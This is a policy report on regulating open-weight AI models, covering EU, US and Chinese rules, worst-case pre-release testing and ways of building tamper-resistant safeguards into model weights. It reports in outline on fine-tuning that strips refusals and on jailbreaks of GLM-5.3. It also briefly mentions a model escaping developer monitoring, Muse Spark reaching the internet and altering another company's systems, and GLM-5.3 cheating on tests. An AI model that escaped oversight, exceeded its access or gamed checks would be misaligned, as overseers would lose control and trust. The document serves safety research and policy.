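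The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner did not name the recipients. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. Both companies can consult their own logs, so those questions are a poor guide to what the Commission would ask Zhipu about someone else's copy of GLM-5.2.

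The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. Open weights make some of this checking easier, because officials can download the model, test it as often as they like and examine derivatives without the developer's help. They would still need the developer's records to check how much computing power the developer used in training or what it knew before release.

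### Three American state laws

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under California's SB 53, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. New York's legislature used similar language in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An open-weight developer can do all of this as well as a closed one. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights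 from theft, but this duty ends when the weights are published, as it does under the EU code.

The revenue threshold could exempt some open-weight developers, because open models earn little relative to how much people use them, but it would still cover a large technology company that publishes weights as a sideline.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and some of them fit open weights badly:

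- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or theft, that leads to death or injury. If the licence lets everyone download and modify the weights, it is hard to see what would be unauthorised.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This fits open weights, and news reports would probably alert the developer to a disaster, though not necessarily to its model's part in it.
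- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. This could happen on anyone's machine, and the developer would depend on that person or on investigators to learn of it.
- A model that deceives its developer in order to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A copy on a stranger's computer has no such controls to escape.

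The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which partly makes up for the developer's limited ability to detect them.

New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A shorter deadline brings reports in sooner once a developer knows of an incident, but it doesn't help the developer find one. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits suit open weights because an auditor can check whether a developer followed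 its own safety policy before publishing a model, but they would reveal little about how other people are using their copies.

Cooley cites reporting that the White House's voluntary, non-public guidelines for reviewing frontier models do not apply to open-weight models. It adds that a company running its own copy of an open-weight model takes on the work of monitoring use, controlling access and maintaining safeguards. Even then, the state laws' reporting duties remain with the developer.

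### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Under the bill, developers of the largest models could not have begun training until they were able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the final text defined as stopping the model's training and the operation of all copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

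Under the last phrase, a developer would have had to be able to turn off the copies on its own servers, but not those that other people had downloaded. Without this limit, the duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of any model the bill covered, because no developer could have met it once the weights were public.

Critics continued to object to the shutdown provision. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that a kill switch would harm open-source development because people would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might later delete. The final definition largely addressed that concern for downloaded copies, but it also meant that the duty would have done nothing about a dangerous model once its weights were public.

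The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against catastrophic harm from their models, including many derivatives made by other people. Open-weight developers worried that they would be responsible for changes they could neither foresee nor prevent. This objection was harder to answer, though supporters could reply that reasonable care doesn't mean a guarantee, and that a developer can foresee in general terms that people will remove a model's safeguards. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, relies mainly on disclosure and contains no shutdown duty.

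### China's advice to developers and communities

The standards committee TC260 publishes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that reached version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that open-source developers and communities work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who has which security obligations.

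Involving the communities is practical because the people who host and adapt models can observe and remove things that the original developer cannot. The recommendation on risk disclosure would also be easy to follow after a model is published. A list of prohibited uses would be harder to enforce. GLM-5.2's MIT licence prohibits no particular use, so Zhipu would need a different licence to make such a list legally binding on users, and would still have trouble discovering who had broken it.

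China's binding rules are stricter for AI services than for model weights. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the country's regulation of domestically hosted AI services as unusually well developed. A company that runs an open model for the Chinese public must therefore answer to a regulator, whether or not it developed the model.

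The Chinese government can control open weights most effectively before anyone else has a copy. Webster has no doubt that it could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. Since it allowed the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider the risk of either unacceptable. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and controllability, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these aims.

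## What checks can be required before release, and can the law require them?

A developer holds all four powers of an operator until it publishes the weights, and a check before then can still stop the release. A useful check must measure the most dangerous model that a capable adversary could make from the weights, because someone may make that model soon after publication. A few developers have run such checks voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models, open or closed, but no authority has to approve a model before its release. US federal law does not require the tests.

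### Testing the model that an adversary could make

A common safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it refuses. This is a fair guide to a closed model's safety because customers use the version the developer tested. But users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguard that this test measures, in under ten minutes for Llama 3.3. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced party could get it to do through further training. They consider it necessary to test deliberately modified versions before release.

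The tester has to decide how capable this imagined adversary is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. The stronger groups matter even if ordinary users are the main worry, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for everyone.

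Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about the adversary unstated, which makes their test results hard to compare. Zhang wants them to specify, before testing, the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state laboratory, for example, may gain little from a model that would greatly help a small group with no trained biologists.

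### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, so they were probably better equipped than most real adversaries.

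Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. The researchers then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what someone could get by evading a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level that calls for stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches this level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

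On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The modified model was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

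The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to link many steps, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

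OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions on which the company based its decision to publish the weights. The first was whether an adversary could bring the model up to High capability, and the second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even strong fine-tuning did not bring the model to High capability, and the comparison with other open models suggested that any advance was small.

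The study was more demanding than a refusal test, but it could still have underestimated what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real adversary might get more out of the model. But they did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the release decision itself.

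### What has changed since

The reassuring result on cybersecurity is now out of date. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier.

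Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, raises a further doubt about how far the gpt-oss result applies to other models. OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

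Few outsiders could have done the same with the published GLM-5.2, because most lacked Zhipu's data, training methods and computing power. But an adversary with similar resources might have come close, and Tse and colleagues say that a worst-case test should account for such an adversary. The test also becomes less reliable over time, since people may develop better training methods and tools after the weights are public.

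### Marginal risk and a baseline that moves

To estimate marginal risk, a tester compares the worst-case version of a new model with what people can already obtain. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, withholding the new one protects almost nobody. The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the scores in Zhipu's model card show:

| Model | Weights published | CyberGym (finding software flaws) | ExploitBench (building attacks) |
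|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed model | 83.6% | 76.5% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scores 22 points above Kimi K3 and 22 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. Its release added a lot to what people could download, though the best closed models were already more capable. Downloadable models are usually the better baseline for judging misuse risk, because the provider of a closed model can monitor customers and cut them off. Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

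The baseline also rises with each release. On CyberGym, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.3 scored even 5 points higher than the model before it in the table, so each developer could have called its advance small. But between mid-June and late August, the best ExploitBench score among these open models more than doubled. A developer with low standards can also make the next release look harmless, because its model becomes part of everyone else's baseline.

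Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of modest releases does not gradually make open models dangerous. An absolute limit would apply no matter what other developers had already published.

The main objection is that once one company has crossed the limit, restraint by the others achieves little and deprives defenders of a useful tool. This is a good argument against a voluntary limit but a much weaker one against a compulsory limit on every developer, because the first company would also have had to stop.

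### Lower thresholds and three zones

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Zhipu published in November 2026, sets a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones. A closed model that is good at finding software flaws may be acceptable if its provider screens customers, watches for abuse and closes suspicious accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, all four groups of potential adversaries get the same ability, and nobody can monitor them.

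Under the framework, a release crosses the threshold when its danger exceeds what society can withstand. The danger depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after modification. A model that is too dangerous to release today could become acceptable later, for example after hospitals and power companies have repaired the flaws it can find.

Each model then falls into one of three zones:

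- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for instance by starting with vetted researchers or an API.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release.

The yellow zone differs most from usual practice for closed models, because an open-weight developer must decide before publication whether the safeguards in the weights are enough on their own. Tse and colleagues warn that estimates of how long those safeguards will last are especially uncertain.

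Developers should also keep reassessing a model after release, although they cannot recall it if its classification moves from yellow to red. If Zhipu moved GLM-5.3 to red, it could still warn defenders, ask hosts for help and apply what it had learned to its next model.

The framework's biggest weakness is that Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold for open models should be. They recommend an overall judgment, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Zhipu would also classify its own products. An outside authority would need more precise criteria before it could enforce the zones.

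### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu tried a staged release before the framework appeared. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as Cornelißen reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026).

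A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying an open release. Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights.

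After the release, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's remaining safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu and wants compulsory testing. Stronger refusals would have offered limited protection, since users could have removed them. Tests of what GLM-5.3 could do after hostile fine-tuning would be more useful, but Zhipu's model card gives scores only for the version it released.

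The delay gave defenders some benefit, because Zhipu's partners had a head start and the company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. By Zhipu's count, its models had found more than 2,400. But two weeks is a short time to repair software that many organisations use. Anthropic could keep its closed model Mythos Preview restricted for as long as it judged necessary. It began giving trusted defenders access in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

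Some evidence suggests that people overestimated the threat from open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. This result is only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

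Outside testing of GLM-5.3 continued into October, when the security company Irregular reported that the model had succeeded at some multistage attacks and had violated instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results. Open weights make independent testing easier, but these findings came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

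### Stages that depend on evidence

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab proposed a path with more stages in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A small group first uses the model through an API, and access later widens to the public under monitoring. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings. The company may publish the weights as the last stage, but only if the evidence supports it.

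Thinking Machines says that it tested its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Even the fine-tuned versions gave no help with dangerous tasks beyond what existing open models offered. The company also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for example because it accepts images and sound, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

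These stages have a practical advantage over a fixed delay, because a developer can keep a model at its current stage if the results are bad. Zhipu announced the length of its delay at the start, although Tse and colleagues say that it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving a model to the next stage or what should stop it from advancing. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would benefit commercially if more developers adopted that stage.

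CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers could eventually offer certain weights only to verified users instead of publishing them. This would preserve some of the research benefits, but every recipient would have to keep the weights from leaking.

### The American review that leaves out open weights

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models before launch. The order gave officials no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration completed the details in August. People familiar with the details told The Wall Street Journal that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as Ramkumar reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt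 U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026).

The government had still not published its framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies had read it, but that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers escape the review, but they have little say in rules that a later government could extend to them.

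In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the exemption for open-weight models, using two Meta models as an example. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the tests a closed version would face.

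Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. It therefore offers a good answer to a common defence of the exemption, that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. This is true, but providers of closed models can monitor use and respond.

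### Anthropic and the industry letter

The two sides of the industry published their positions within three days of each other in July 2026. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that 235 companies eventually signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI. Willison explains in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the letter was meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

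Anthropic responded that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models. It called for mandatory tests before release of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model does not behave as its developer intends). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The company rejects the assumption that wide access necessarily favours defenders. It fears that a future model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

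The letter's case for openness is strong against a general ban but weaker against testing, since a model that passes could still be published. Supporters of open weights have a better objection to how the tests might work. If officials test a closed model with its filters on and an open model without safeguards, the open model will fail at a lower level of ability. A formally neutral rule could therefore restrict open developers much more. Tse and colleagues would accept this difference because the danger after release also differs, but it makes the choice of threshold a commercial issue as well as a safety one.

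Anthropic would gain if a test kept competing open models off the market. Its statement also leaves out details, including the exact capability threshold and what should happen to a model that fails. A small company might be unable to afford a test like the one in OpenAI's study, which assumed an adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A government institute could run the test instead if it had enough staff and access to the weights before release.

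Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) raises another objection, that policy often targets openness when the real problem is misconduct, such as chip smuggling and the fraudulent use of American companies' APIs. The government can pursue both without restricting open weights. But enforcement against smuggling can't replace a test, because it would not show whether a lawfully trained model was dangerous.

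### Testing in exchange for legal protection

AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft of their models. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed that companies claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

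This would give companies a reason to accept outside checks without a general licensing law. It could also draw users away from Chinese models, which the institute considers a security risk. But it would bind only companies that wanted the protection, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to join. The promised schedule could pressure evaluators to pass a model on time. To resist, they would need clear authority to delay a release without the company losing its protection.

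### Would a licence to publish be constitutional?

If model weights count as speech under the US First Amendment, a law requiring official approval before publication would be a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

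Legal writers disagree about whether free-speech law protects model weights. One article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that language models have a strong claim to protection because they are models of human expression. If so, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a law and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Another Lawfare article disputes that there is a general right to distribute weights. It discusses an earlier case in which a court protected encryption code, but people can read source code in a way they can't read billions of numerical weights.

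Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two. A model's answers may express opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds, so they are hard to treat as one person's message to another. But the article accepts that some laws on models or weights could be unconstitutional.

The design of the rule may matter as much as the legal status of weights. A duty to test a model and report the results interferes with publication less than a licence does. A licence would probably be easier to defend if it had public criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a court. The White House's review would be a poor template, because its framework is secret and companies may disagree with officials about which models count as state of the art. A limit based on measured dangerous abilities would also be easier to justify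 than one aimed at all open weights.

### Developers beyond a country's reach

Even a constitutional American law could not directly stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban would keep legitimate American companies from using the weights while bad actors abroad still downloaded them. Anthropic similarly argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would restrict companies that are unlikely to be planning attacks.

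MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and those companies are subject to American law. A ban could therefore keep a dangerous model from many ordinary users, though probably not from a determined group.

He also suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the US market for all models, foreign and domestic. This would give Chinese developers that sell services to Americans a reason to comply, but a developer that mainly gives its weights away has less revenue to lose. The EU faces a similar difficulty. Its testing duties cover foreign developers that put models on the European market, but a fine is harder to collect from a company with no business there.

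A rule is easiest to enforce in the developer's own country. Webster concluded that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so a Chinese testing requirement could have held back GLM-5.3 more effectively than an American one. Anthropic acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global and included China. It thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing their spread is also in China's interest. The American and Chinese governments would still need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and trust each other's tests.

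## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that no operator is needed?

Developers can make some dangerous abilities slower and more expensive to restore, but nobody has shown that a safeguard built into a large, current model can withstand a determined person who has the weights. The goal is a safeguard that developers build in during training and that still works when strangers own the copies, just as a nuclear waste repository is meant to stay safe with nobody tending it. Trained refusals fall far short of this goal because free tools can remove them within minutes.

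Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one laborious. Tamper resistance is a measure of how laborious it is. Researchers usually express it as the amount of text or the number of fine-tuning steps an adversary needs. Each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of text. The three main ways to increase tamper resistance are to keep hazardous material out of the training data, to train the model to resist later changes, and to confine hazardous abilities to parts of the model that developers remove before release.

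### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers add refusal training late in a model's training, and it changes how the model responds more than the information it stores, so an adversary who removes the refusals can get that information immediately. If the model was never trained on the hazardous material, the adversary has to find that material and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of terms such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version had a small AI model review some of the flagged documents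 and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million word fragments of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid those later safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

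These models were much weaker than the leading open models, and the test measured knowledge of fairly harmless facts related to weapons, not the ability to make one. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the test's original multiple-choice questions, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering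 worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones.

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about it. After refusal training, a model filtered with Rathi and Radford's most thorough method refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one. The model filtered by removing whole documents from its training data did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

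Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime does not depend on precise knowledge. Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). For example, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

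### What filtering does not prevent

Data filtering had less encouraging results in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

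This is stronger evidence against light filtering than against filtering in general, because a model can learn a lot from half of a large dataset. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish. If a law only required developers to "filter hazardous data", they could therefore comply by using a filter that achieved very little.

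A filtered model can also use information that someone supplies with a question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a paper's summary containing the answer, the models did well. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood supplied information combined with fine-tuning.

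How much this matters depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can give a model a search tool could also do the search themselves. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether large models that know a subject also search better than those that don't.

Another weakness is how little it may cost to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the 300 million word fragments used in their attack are not very much, and that anyone equipped for 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. The attack needed two data-centre processors for about 17 hours. Good hazardous text may be harder to get than computing power. Theirs came from a biology, chemistry and cybersecurity collection that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000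 to produce. That expense would slow down a lone novice, but only until a well-funded group paid it and uploaded the retrained model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo by combining it with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion weights, an adversary then needed 2.09 million word fragments of fine-tuning text, about as much as fifteen or twenty books, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This twentyfold increase started from a very small obstacle, although the method's advantage grew with model size.

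### Training a model to resist later changes

Tamper-resistant training can start from a finished model, whereas filtering has to happen before the main training run, which a developer may be unable to repeat. The developer simulates an adversary's fine-tuning, checks whether the model becomes harmful, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times in the hope that real attacks will fail too.

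*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, TAR, and presented it as the first to survive rigorous attacks by its own creators. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because later evaluations by two other teams found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences like TAR often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Developers can test only the attacks they think of, and small changes in an attack's settings can greatly change the result.

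*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make these comparisons fairer. This is the study mentioned earlier that defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models it tested. The researchers ran nine kinds of modification on each model and searched 40 combinations of settings for each. A separate AI model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. The researchers counted a modification only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but has become incompetent is less dangerous.

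Under attack, every model reached a harm score above 0.74, including five with extra defences. The defence TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's general-knowledge score fell from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

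Some defences may still help prevent accidental weakening of a model's refusals. Fine-tuning can cause this even when a company only wants to adapt a model to its own work. One defence lowered the average harm score after such fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

Newer methods have better reported results. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates longer attacks and saves computing power by using each one for several rounds of defence. On three benchmarks, PATCHER cut the success rate of attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, without making the model less useful. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and TAR's history is a good reason to wait for outsiders to repeat them. A relative reduction also doesn't show how often attacks still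 succeed.

### Separating hazardous abilities into removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to use it. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but training a leading model twice would be very expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to get both versions. The team, from AE Studio and Anthropic, added small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. On text about viruses, training always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. Most of the specialist knowledge should then collect in the module. A developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own service for approved users.

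The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the modular approach needed one training run where filtering would have needed five. The two methods also performed similarly on virology in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. GLM-5.2 is about 150 times larger than the biggest of these.

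Modules have an advantage over filtering when developers can't label all their data correctly, as is likely with trillions of words. With labels on only half of the data, the filtered models still did as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model given 85% of the usual training. The modular model did only as well as one given 60%, which is a clear improvement but still leaves it with substantial ability in those subjects.

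Once the weights are public, this method protects about as well as filtering and has much the same weaknesses. The team tested hostile fine-tuning on only about half a million word fragments, and expects an adversary with more text or computing power to recover part of what the developer removed. The team did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

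### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

A developer can remove specialist virology and still have a good general assistant, though removing one subject can weaken related ones. Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology when they lost medicine. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. A defender who looks for a software flaw to repair it needs most of the same knowledge as an attacker, and both need to program well. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering, and Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that can separate abilities that overlap so heavily.

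Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on research papers and tested its removal by measuring how badly the model then predicted such papers. But the model might still be good at breaking into systems without the module, because its shared part was trained on a large collection of ordinary code.

Filtering the original data might also have done little to stop GLM-5.3 from becoming much better at building attacks, because that improvement came from later training, with no change to the base model. Thoroughly removing knowledge of attacks would hurt defenders too, since a model without it would have been little help to Hugging Face's security team.

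### Could tamper resistance become a legal duty?

A duty to make safeguards durable, like other duties before release, would require no power over anyone's copy. But regulators would need a standard for judging compliance, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

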